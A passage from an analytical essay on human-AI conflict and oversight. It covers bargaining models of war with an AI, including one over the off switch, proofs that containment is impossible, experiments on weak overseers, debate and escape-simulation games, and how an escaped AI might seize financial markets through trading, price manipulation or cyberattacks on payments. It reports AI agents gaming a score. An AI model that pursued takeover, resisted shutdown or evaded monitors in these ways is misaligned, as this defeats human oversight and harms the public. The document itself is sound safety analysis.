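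Creating the stronger party does not guarantee control over it, however. Sudan's government lost control of a militia it had created. People may also understand an AI less well than one government understands another, even if they trained the AI themselves. Even a hostile government is fairly predictable, because it consists of people who need food and worry about their families.

### What protects small states

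Small states owe much of their safety to rival powers, norms against conquest and the difficulty of occupying a country that resists. Rival AIs might protect people if each preferred an independent humanity to one that another AI controlled. They might just as well divide the world between them, as Poland's neighbours divided Poland.

Norms might be harder to establish with an AI than between states. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that countries at war can limit the fighting by stopping at lines that both sides recognise, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and other weapons. These limits usually depend on some symmetry. An army may spare enemy cities partly so that the enemy will spare its own, but an AI might have no cities or civilians to protect. Its data centres might stand inside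 human cities, so that people could not attack them without killing other people.

Goldstein suggests creating the missing symmetry. People could publish a list that matched each human city with a group of computers they would target if an AI attacked that city, or they could give AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. Either measure would give an AI something to lose. But a territory would also give it a base outside human control, which people who fear a takeover want to prevent.

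The difficulty of occupying a hostile population protects people well as long as AI depends on them. Workers have to make the chips, repair the cables and keep the power stations running, and a general strike would do an AI great harm. If robots could do all of this work, the AI would not need to govern people or win their cooperation, and a hostile population would be a much smaller problem for it than it was for the Americans in Vietnam.

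### What each side would accept

War destroys part of what two sides are fighting over, so both could do better by agreeing how to divide it. Political scientists therefore need to explain why wars happen at all. James Fearon set out the standard model in 1995, and Goldstein applies it to conflict between people and AI.

Suppose the stakes are worth 1 and the winner of a war takes everything. The AI would win with probability 0.9, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. The AI then expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war, so it would reject any peace that gives it less. Humanity expects 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so it would prefer any positive share to fighting. Every division that gives the AI between 0.8 and 1 is at least as good as war for both sides.

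Goldstein instead assumes that war destroys a fraction *d* of the whole, so a side that wins with probability *p* can expect *p*(1 − *d*). If *d* is 0.2, which keeps the total loss the same as before, the AI can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and humanity 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The numbers change a little, but both sides still prefer a range of peaceful bargains to war.

This is encouraging for anyone who mainly fears a war, but much less so for anyone who wants people to stay in control, because people living in peace on a fifth of the world's resources would have no say over the rest.

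Bargaining can also fail if the AI and people disagree about the AI's chance of winning a fight. If each side would lose 0.1 of the total at stake by fighting, and the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.9, it expects 0.8 from fighting and demands at least that much. If people put the AI's chance at 0.5, they expect 0.4 from fighting and demand at least that much. The two demands add up to 1.2, which is more than the total, so no division can satisfy both.

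Goldstein thinks disagreements of this kind are especially likely with AI. Test scores are little help in predicting who would win a conflict, and there has never been a war between humans and AI to learn from. Both sides would have reasons to bluff. Many people might also assume that AI will always be docile, and so see no need to bargain with it.

### Why a rising power cannot keep its promise

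A bargain can also fail when both sides agree about the odds, if those odds are going to change. Suppose the AI's chance of winning a war is 0.5 this year and will be 0.9 from next year on. It offers to split everything equally for good. People can see in advance that next year it will be able to expect 0.8 from a war, 0.3 more than it would get by keeping its promise, and that nobody will be able to enforce that promise.

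Suppose people and an AI are dividing something worth 1 a year for five years. If they go to war, the winner keeps all of it for the full five years, and each side loses 0.1 a year from the fighting. With an even chance of winning, people who fight now can expect 0.4 a year, or 2 in total. The most they can get from peace is everything this year and 0.2 in each of the next four, or 1.8 in total. So they do better by fighting, even though a lasting equal split would give each side 2.5.

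A promise would be enough if the AI meant to keep it and people could be sure of that. Otherwise the declining side has a reason to strike early, and the rising side, expecting this, may strike first. Goldstein cites Israel, which bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. He also reports Fearon's later argument that bargaining can often cope with gradual shifts in power. Sudden jumps are more dangerous, and Goldstein thinks AI may well make them, either because new abilities appear unexpectedly in training or because AI systems improve themselves.

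Some bargains would themselves shift power. Agreeing to keep an off switch would weaken an AI in every later negotiation, and agreeing to remove it would weaken people. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over high ground that gives its holder a military advantage. The shift in power makes the off switch, which is central to human control, one of the hardest things to bargain over. His main remedies are to measure AI's abilities better and to limit how fast they grow.

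Goldstein applies the model only to AI with roughly human-level power. He writes that it reveals nothing interesting about a vastly stronger AI, just as it reveals nothing about people who step on anthills. If an AI is almost certain to win a conflict and would lose almost nothing by fighting, the same calculation gives it almost everything. The model is therefore useful mainly for a period when people and AI are nearly equal in power, which may never occur if AI advances very suddenly.

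### How much people could keep without alignment

An agreement can be better than war and still leave people worse off than before they built the AI. Mohseni uses a bargaining model to ask when people would be at least as well off as before.

In his model there is one unit of resources, and people receive a share *x* of it. Their welfare is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, people have all the resources and *s* is 1, so their welfare is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive, *s* is 5, and people reach the same welfare with one fifth of the resources, since 5*x* is then 1.

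An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them a share only if it gets something in return or avoids some harm. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human help, so that human cooperation is worth 1 − θ to it. Let γ be the fraction of its full output that people could make it lose if no agreement were reached. People can be better off than before AI only if

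1/*s* < (1 − θ) + γ.

The left side is the share people need, and the right side is their leverage. If *s* is 5, and assuming people can keep working on a fifth of the resources, the condition is as follows.

| What the AI could produce without people | What cooperation is worth to it | Harm people must be able to do to its output |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | none |
| 80% | 20% | more than 0% |
| 90% | 10% | more than 10% |
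| 100% | 0% | more than 20% |

Once an unaligned AI needs nothing from people, they can keep their fifth of its output only if they could make it lose more than that. Even then, an acceptable bargain is possible but not guaranteed, because an AI with overwhelming bargaining power would offer people just enough to keep them working or stop them from walking away.

People's leverage over the AI depends on the share of its output they could destroy. If they could destroy 30 units out of 100, their leverage would be 30%, which would be enough. If output then grew to 1,000 units and they could still destroy only 30, their leverage would fall to 3%. But if AI had meanwhile made human resources 50 times as productive as before AI, people would need only 2%, and 3% would still be enough. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether people's needs shrink faster than their leverage. Mohseni doubts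 that needs can keep shrinking forever, because people will always require some land, food and energy.

Mohseni also calculates how much weight the AI would have to give human welfare in its decisions once people have no leverage. If people need a fifth of the resources, the minimum is 24% for an AI whose capability is 1 in the model's units and 97% for one whose capability is 100. He warns that these percentages depend on the choice of units, so the only meaningful result is that the requirement rises with capability. It rises towards perfect alignment if the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that it can always use more resources. An AI that wanted only to run one railway well would need much less alignment.

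Much of the pessimism comes from Mohseni's explicit assumptions that as an AI becomes more capable, it will depend less on people, bargain harder, lose proportionally less from a conflict and be able to do people more harm. None of these assumptions follows from the model. For example, the AI's dependence on people may never end if the economy keeps creating new tasks that only people can do. Most of his results also treat humanity and the AI each as a single party.

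Several economic arguments for optimism are still subject to Mohseni's condition that what people sell must be worth more than the share they need. Competition among AIs for human workers would raise wages, but never above the value of the workers' cooperation. Comparative advantage implies that people might always have something useful to sell, but not that it would be worth enough to meet the condition. Horses could still pull ploughs after the tractor arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half.

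A group of people also has leverage only if nobody else can supply what it supplies. If several countries could make the chips an AI needed, they would undercut one another until each was no better off than without a deal. A single country that controlled the supply might do very well but share little of its gains with everyone else.

There are some apparent counterexamples in nature. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria and have lived inside much larger cells for over a billion years. Mohseni replies that such partnerships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. One microbe, *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had performed. Farm animals have survived because humans control their breeding, which is not the kind of relationship people hope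 to have with AI.

### Law and trade instead of control

Some writers think people could live well among superior AIs without controlling them. Robin Hanson thinks people could live like pensioners on what they own. In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he says this would require robots to keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves.

If robots relied on the same laws as humans, they would have a reason not to rob people, because doing so would weaken those laws. But the robots might be able to exclude people from the law without weakening it for one another, as colonial powers did when they protected property at home and seized land abroad. Mohseni adds that somebody would have to enforce the law once people had no leverage. If another AI enforced it, that AI's attitude to people would matter, and if it obeyed because of an internal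 constraint, that would be a form of alignment.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property and make contracts, so that people and AIs would both gain from continued trade and have more to lose from a war. Mohseni points out that the gains from trade disappear once the AI no longer needs anything from people, and that Salib and Goldstein leave the most capable AIs out of their proposal for much the same reason. The proposal is a sensible way to keep the peace with an AI that still wants what people sell, but it doesn't solve the problem of superintelligence.

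In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that an AI with legal freedom would have less reason to deceive people, because it could pursue its aims openly. He is writing about the fairly near future, when he expects some AI agents to have aims of their own but none to be able to take over by force. If he is right, people could grant this freedom while they still had leverage, which is also when Mohseni thinks binding commitments are most likely to work.

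Mohseni reports and partly accepts Barnett's more general argument that an AI that does not need people has less reason to exploit or harm them, and that they lose nothing if it can get everything it wants without taking what they have. They would be worse off if it wanted the same land, energy or materials, which it could get without attacking them, by outbidding them.

Barnett's point is most convincing when the AI has limited goals and people want only to live comfortably. Mohseni shows that people who also want to be able to correct the AI need some alignment even when its goals are limited, because each correction may stop it from doing something it values. The more likely people are to correct the AI, the more it must care about them to let them keep that power.

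## Whether a less capable overseer can check a more capable system

The case for human control depends on people noticing when an AI goes wrong. Papers claiming to prove that nobody could reliably do this with a superintelligence establish much less than their titles suggest, so most of the useful evidence comes from experiments in which weaker overseers check stronger AI systems.

### A proof from the halting problem

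The best-known proof is in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), which a journal published in 2021. It relies on a result about the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can give the right answer in every case.

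The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose someone has a perfect harm-checker, which can tell for any program and any input whether running the program will harm people.
2. Choose any program and call it T. Write a second program that runs T in isolation and then, if T ever stops, opens the gates of a dam above a town.
3. The second program does harm if T stops, and otherwise does none.
4. So anyone who used the harm-checker on the second program would also learn whether T stops.
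5. T could be any program at all, so the harm-checker would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so there can be no perfect harm-checker.

For example, T might test the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop if it found one that was not the sum of two prime numbers. To certify that the town was safe, the harm-checker would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which no one has done since it was proposed in 1742.

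Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can, and the journal version of their paper concludes that "total containment" is impossible in principle. Rice's theorem, a related result, extends the problem from harm to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to alignment. Yampolskiy also appeals to such results.

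### What the proof leaves open

The proof rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but people only need to be right about the program they plan to run. For example, it is easy to see that a program that prints the date and stops is harmless.

People can sometimes solve particular cases of a problem even when no general method can solve it. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss one such problem, the busy beaver problem, which is to find how much a program of a given size can write before it stops. When they wrote, mathematicians had failed to analyse about 40 of the five-state machines, which are tiny compared with any phone app. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of them with a computer-checked proof.

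A checker could also sort programs into "proved safe", "proved harmful" and "don't know", and people could run only those in the first group. Such a checker is consistent with Turing's result, which implies only that some safe programs will end up under "don't know". Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but they argue that developers can build provably aligned ones from a finite set of proven parts. They would also require every AI to stop after a finite number of steps.

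Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such proofs work only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. A superintelligence meant to help with epidemics or poverty would have to take in the state of the world, and would be far too complex for such a proof. I think this is the real difficulty, but it is an engineering problem rather than a logical one. Nobody can yet prove this kind of result about a large language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, or define harm precisely enough for a proof.

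The proof also doesn't depend on the machine's intelligence. It applies equally to the unintelligent program that opens the dam and to the software in a phone. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs every day without proof that they are safe, usually without disaster. They say computability theory cannot answer whether a superintelligence could be safe in the same practical sense. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, likewise says that the proof does not rule out practical work on safety.

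### Uncontrollable by definition

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, tries to reach a stronger conclusion without mathematics. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human. To control it, a human would have to limit what it can do, but anyone who does that must be at least as intelligent as it is. So a human who controlled one would be at least as intelligent as something more intelligent than every human, which is a contradiction.

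The third step, that only its equals can limit a superintelligence, assumes the conclusion. Since humans are less intelligent than a superintelligence, the step amounts to claiming that humans can't limit it. The step also doesn't follow from the definition of a superintelligence. A real one might never let someone unplug the only computer it runs on, but there is no contradiction in supposing that someone did.

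Rudnick himself describes a fungus that makes infected ants climb a plant and bite a leaf, although the fungus is less intelligent than the ant. He answers that his premise concerns only superintelligences, and admits that he doesn't know why they would be different. To make the premise plausible, he notes that no human could win a fair game of chess against the program AlphaZero. He also cites two role-playing experiments in which Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI, persuaded someone to let him out. These examples are reasons to expect that humans would lose a contest with a superintelligence, and he may well be right, but they cannot make that result true by definition.

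Rudnick also considers an AI that receives a goal from people while it is still no cleverer than they are, and keeps the goal as it improves. He says this would not be "significant" control, which must last as long as the AI does, because even a cosmic ray altering the AI's memory could change the goal. By that standard even a much more intelligent overseer would fail, since cosmic rays could damage its safeguards too. The argument shows only that control can't be perfectly guaranteed, which few people would deny.

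### Where checking is easier than producing

An overseer doesn't have to be able to do the work it checks. If you ask a stranger for the prime factors of 8,051 and he answers 83 and 97, you can confirm the answer in under a minute by multiplying them, however clever or dishonest he is. Finding the factors yourself by trying the primes in order would take 23 attempts. With numbers hundreds of digits long, a computer can still do the multiplication instantly, but finding the factors can take longer than anyone could wait.

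Much valuable work is hard to check. Suppose an AI spends the equivalent of two years studying why a city's schools are failing, then recommends a reform. Verifying the recommendation might mean repeating most of the study, or adopting the reform and waiting ten years. Even then, it would be hard to say what had caused the results. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports a finding that human oversight scales worst where tasks are easy to perform and hard to verify.

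AI research is partly work of this kind, and developers are handing more of it to AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight this research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could widen the gap, or narrow it, since AI tools can also help overseers. Companies may also decide that oversight they could afford is not worth the money or the delay.

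Even an easy check may cover only part of what matters. A program can pass every test of whether it sorts a hospital's records correctly and still send copies of them to somebody else. If a stranger says that 83 and 97 are the factors of 8,051, multiplying them is a complete check because the factors are all anyone wanted.

### Weak models that train strong ones

Nobody can yet test how well people supervise a superintelligence, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used a weak AI in place of the people. They first trained a small model on correct answers to a task. The small model then labelled new examples, with many mistakes, and they trained a much larger model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do.

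They measured success as the share of the gap in performance that the large model recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, a large model trained on its labels is right 75% of the time, and the same model trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, then the gains over the supervisor are 15 and 20 points. The share is 15/20, or 0.75. A share of 0 means that the large model trained on the supervisor's labels did no better than the supervisor.

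The large models nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest model often recovered more than half the gap. With the weakest supervisor it recovered about 25%, but this rose to nearly 80% when training also rewarded the model for keeping its own answers where they differed from the labels. On chess puzzles, the share recovered was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% when the two models were similar in size. It was usually only about 10% on predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. This result is the most worrying, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

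The method works because the large model already has most of the ability it needs, so the labels only have to draw it out. Burns and colleagues warn that this may have been easier in their experiment than it will be later, because their models had learned from text by people who could do the tasks, and no such text exists for tasks beyond human ability. A superhuman AI would also be very good at predicting what its supervisors will say, and might learn to tell them what they already believe. The student in the experiment had nothing to gain by hiding what it knew. In later experiments on images, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the share recovered fell steadily as the gap in ability widened.

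At first sight, the newest result is much more impressive. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an experiment at Anthropic that Import AI (2026) covered in April 2026. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on a set of chatbot replies and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents, working in parallel for five days at a total cost of about $18,000, recovered 0.97 of it.

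Both models in that test were small, and the success didn't carry over to a large one. When the researchers tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied the method badly. The agents also gamed the scoring in ways the researchers hadn't anticipated. The agents could improve so quickly only because the researchers had the correct answers and could score every attempt. Wen and colleagues accept that many alignment problems can't be scored like this, but hope a general solution to weak supervision would help with those too.

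### Debate before a weaker judge

Another way to help a weak overseer is to have two strong AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018. Suppose one debater claims that White can force a win from a certain chess position. The other chooses a reply for Black, the first chooses White's next move, and so on until the game ends. The judge only has to look at the final position, instead of billions of possible games.

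*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the theoretical result that a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer with a modest memory could solve given unlimited time. But real debaters don't play optimally, and a dishonest one may offer an argument so tangled that its opponent can't show the judge where the mistake is.

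Researchers usually compare debate with one-sided advice, where a single AI defends an answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot is ordinarily getting one-sided advice. In earlier experiments, judges were more accurate after a debate than after one-sided advice if the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But debate helped most when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge, so part of the benefit may have come from the debaters quoting relevant passages.

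Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed both complications. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended it. The same model also acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer. A weaker model that could see the whole problem then judged whether the answer was right. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones.

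| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4, within chance |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2, within chance |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

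Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet a critic made it a much better judge of other solutions. Debate helped mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues found that it helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and when the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. They call this a hypothesis, since they had only five pairs. A single criticism produced almost all the improvement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Every problem had an answer that a program could verify, so the experiment doesn't show whether debate would help with something like the school reform.

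Debate may help people more than it helps weaker AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the safety of mirror life. The experiments involved 507 people, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the accuracy of people judging alone from 41.3% to 57.6%, while those given one-sided advice ended at about 50%. Weighted voting among several judges was the most accurate, at 65.3%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could have been due to chance.

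This is a real improvement in a setting where people are easily misled. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuade about as well as accurate ones when only one side is speaking. But the judges had only two answers to choose from, so guessing would have been right half the time, and single judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time after a debate. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related claim instead of the one debated, accuracy rose by about eight points, too little to distinguish from chance.

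### Oversight across a widening gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how fast oversight gets worse as the overseer falls behind. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent that tried to defeat it, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. If the overseer's rating at a game is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

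1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer 400 points behind at the game itself therefore wins one time in eleven. A 400-point gap in general ability may matter more or less, depending on the game. The researchers estimated how often oversight would succeed with a general gap of that size.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
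| Debate | Pick the side that is telling the truth | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that the opponent hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% looks much the best, but a judge would be right 50% of the time by guessing, so this is close to no oversight. Success rates fell further for larger capability gaps.

These estimates already allow for working in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose the overseer is 800 points weaker than the AI it must check, but the game gives overseers an advantage worth 400 points. In a single step, the overseer wins 9% of the time. With two steps of 400 points, each succeeds half the time, and both succeed 25% of the time. Four steps work best, with each succeeding 76% of the time and all four succeeding 33% of the time.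 With eight, each step is more likely to succeed, but the chance that all of them do drops to 27%. If the game gives overseers no advantage, extra steps don't help.

The risk of failure also accumulates over time. If each new generation of AI carried a 10% risk of a permanent loss of control, people would have a less than 50% chance of still being in control after seven generations.

The exact percentages deserve little trust because the games are simple, the models are now old, and the researchers told them to misbehave. The more useful finding is that the task affects whether greater ability helps the overseer or the opponent more. It helped the villagers more than the killer in Mafia, but it helped the opponent more in Backdoor Code, mainly because stronger models wrote more working code, not because they hid the flaws better. People may therefore be able to improve their chances by choosing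 the tasks and the form of oversight, and Engels and colleagues recommend looking for arrangements that favour the overseer from the start.

### Monitors and written reasoning

An overseer may also watch how an AI works instead of judging only the result. People can't review everything that thousands of fast agents do, so they will need other AI systems to do much of the monitoring. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that these monitors would face the same risks as the agents they monitor, and that a monitor can identify a problem without preventing it.

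Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and even a weak monitor can make use of it. Somebody who could never have devised the model's plan may still recognise a sentence in the reasoning about deceiving the user. This works only while the reasoning stays readable and reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of the model it released in September 2026 was harder to monitor than that of its earlier models.

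## How an AI might gain control of financial markets, and what would stop it

An AI that escaped its overseers would still have to gain power over something. If it chose financial markets, "control" could mean at least four things:

- owning a large share of the world's wealth
- moving prices at will
- disabling the systems that make payments and complete trades
- becoming the adviser or trader that institutions cannot do without

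An AI might gain one kind of control over financial markets without the others. For example, a hacker who shuts down a payment network doesn't own the money in it, and a very rich investor may not know how to shut one down.

### Getting rich by trading

An AI that started with one million dollars and doubled its money every month would have about a trillion dollars after 20 months, and roughly half of the world's private wealth after another eight. To begin, it would need only some money, an account in somebody's name and better forecasts than other traders.

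The difficulty is that large trades move prices against the trader. Someone who wants a few shares pays the lowest price on offer, but a large buyer uses up the cheap offers and must pay more for the rest. On average, the price moves with the square root of the amount traded:

price change = *Y* × σ × √(*Q*/*V*)

Here *Q* is the amount traded, *V* is the total that everyone trades in a day, σ is the daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price change), and *Y* is a number close to 1. The table uses *Y* = 1 and σ = 2%.

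| Order as a share of the day's volume | Price change |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 2% |

*The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) puts *Y* at about 0.5 for American shares, which would halve these figures. The last row is an extrapolation, because orders above 10% of a day's volume were rare in the Tokyo trading records that Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues studied in *The "double" square-root law* (2025).

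The rule is unusually well supported. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, confirmed it with eight years of data from every account that traded liquid shares in Tokyo. Maitrier and colleagues also shuffled the traders' identities, so that orders from unrelated traders counted as one large order. These artificial orders moved prices as much as real ones, which suggests that prices respond to the trading itself, regardless of who trades or what they know. Splitting an order into more pieces makes little difference. A superintelligence might time its trades better than other traders, but it would still bear the cost of moving prices against itself.

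Suppose an AI knows that a share is 0.5% too cheap, and that $1 billion of the shares change hands each day. Its buying raises the price, closing the gap once it has bought $62.5 million worth. By then it has made about $104,000, ignoring the cost of selling. Buying more would lose money, so an AI with $100 billion could make no more on this trade than one with $100 million. An AI that started with $1 million and put everything into each trade could double its money in about 150 such trades. Going from $500 billion to $1 trillion would take about 4.8 million trades, or 19 years at a thousand every trading day.

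By the same rule, profit grows with the cube of the gap, so a share 5% too cheap would earn the AI a thousand times as much as one 0.5% too cheap. But bigger mistakes are harder to find, each one disappears when somebody corrects it, and rivals with their own AI would be looking too. The first doublings could therefore be very fast and the later ones slow, though nobody knows how many large mistakes a superintelligence would find.

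Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with a story about a company that grows rich from a secret superintelligence. The AI, called Prometheus, earns its first money from small online jobs. It then makes films and series, and later designs new technology, which the company sells through front companies. The team uses the money and its own news channels to gain political power. Selling products is a more plausible route to great wealth than trading, because a trader can beat the market only at other traders' expense, while people will pay for new products they want. It is also slower and more visible, since somebody has to build factories, satisfy regulators and pay taxes.

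In Tegmark's story, people own the companies. An AI cannot currently own anything, so it would need people or companies to hold its wealth, and they might keep it for themselves.

### Moving prices

To move prices, an AI would need a lot of money, false information that other traders believed, or the ability to recognise when a market was fragile. Two accidents with ordinary software have shown that it could move them within minutes.

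On 6 May 2010, American share indices were already down over 4% when they fell a further 5–6% in minutes, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate futures and shares. The report, as quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, says that an investment company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion in all, at 2:32 p.m. These contracts are bets on the S&P 500 share index. The company's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It therefore sold faster as trading increased, even when the increase came from others trying to get out.

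By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and less than 1% of the buy orders from the start of the day remained. Software at the Chicago exchange then paused trading for five seconds, during which traders could place orders but not complete them. Prices steadied and began to recover. But many individual shares kept falling, and some traded at a penny or at $100,000. Most prices were back near their earlier levels by 3:08. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' own regulator, agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% away from those at 2:40, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

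CME Group (2010), which runs the Chicago exchange, disputed the emphasis on one seller. The 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume, and that seller made less than 5% of the sales during the steepest three and a half minutes. The square-root rule partly supports this objection, since with 2% volatility an order of that size would normally move the price by about 0.2%. But the rule describes normal trading, which that afternoon's was not. Duffy (2010) told the US Senate on CME's behalf that the price fell 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second as several traders sold 1,100 contracts. Those contracts were worth roughly $55 million. An AI that could tell when buyers had disappeared might therefore move a whole market with fairly little money.

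This is partly because fast traders rarely hold large positions for long. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined holdings of the market's intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed the whole sale.

Knight Capital, a large American broker, had a trading accident on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC (2013), Knight had left a defective function in its order-sending program, and a badly installed update caused some orders to trigger it. The program could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. Courthouse News quotes the regulator's finding that Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks that it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of 74 others. Knight lost more than $460 million.

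Nobody outside Knight stopped the program, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. Knight survived because investors put in $400 million within days. In one respect its case is much less alarming than the flash crash, because the firm responsible bore most of the loss. That gives a firm a strong reason to install better controls, but an AI willing to bankrupt the company it traded through would not have that reason.

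American exchanges have circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading after a large price move. If the S&P 500 falls 7%, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% the market closes for the day. Individual shares have their own limits. The pandemic triggered four market-wide halts in March 2020. Circuit breakers are useful against an AI that acts faster than people can, because they need no human decision. However, currency trading, most of which takes place outside exchanges, has no equivalent.

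Moving a price for a few minutes is also much easier than holding it at the new level. Other traders can profit by taking the opposite side, so the AI would have to keep buying or selling. In September 1992 the Bank of England spent billions trying to hold up the pound, and failed within a day.

Several AIs might distort prices without planning to. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, I. Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which programs with private information learned to trade by trial and error. The programs came to make cartel-like profits, although they had no agreement and could not communicate.

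Dou and colleagues identify two ways this happens. In some markets, each program trades gently until an unusual price suggests that a rival is trading aggressively, then trades aggressively itself for a while, which punishes the rival. In others, the programs learn badly. A program tries an aggressive trade, loses by chance and avoids such trades from then on, even though they would be profitable on average. Once this has happened to all of them, they all trade gently and share higher profits at other investors' expense.

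Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so the trading programs can't be colluding. He is right about the ordinary meaning of the word, but other investors lose the money whether or not the behaviour is called collusion, and a regulator looking for secret agreements would find none. The Wharton result comes from a simulation and doesn't establish that real trading programs behave this way.

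In *The Financial World of AI* (Davey, 2017), Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, says that an AI may also learn for itself to manipulate markets by misleading other traders. His team reproduced spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, in laboratory models to learn how to detect it. He also hopes to redesign markets to make such tricks unprofitable.

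### Disabling payments and clearing

An AI could attack payments without capital or skill at forecasting, but it would need a way into the computers of banks, payment networks or clearing houses. Clearing houses stand between buyers and sellers and complete a trade if one side fails to pay. Once inside any of these systems, the AI could cause serious disruption within hours.

The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (May 2026) treats AI-driven cyberattacks as a danger to the whole financial system. It describes Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, even when used by non-experts. Banks use much of the same software and many of the same suppliers, so one weakness might let an attacker into many banks at once. Attackers can also find and exploit a weakness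 faster than defenders can repair it. If several institutions failed together, customers might rush to withdraw their money, and banks would have to sell assets cheaply to pay them.

Shared software can cause this kind of trouble even without an attacker. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, some of them at banks. Most businesses recovered within days, but in a deliberate attack, an attacker still inside the system could interfere with the repairs.

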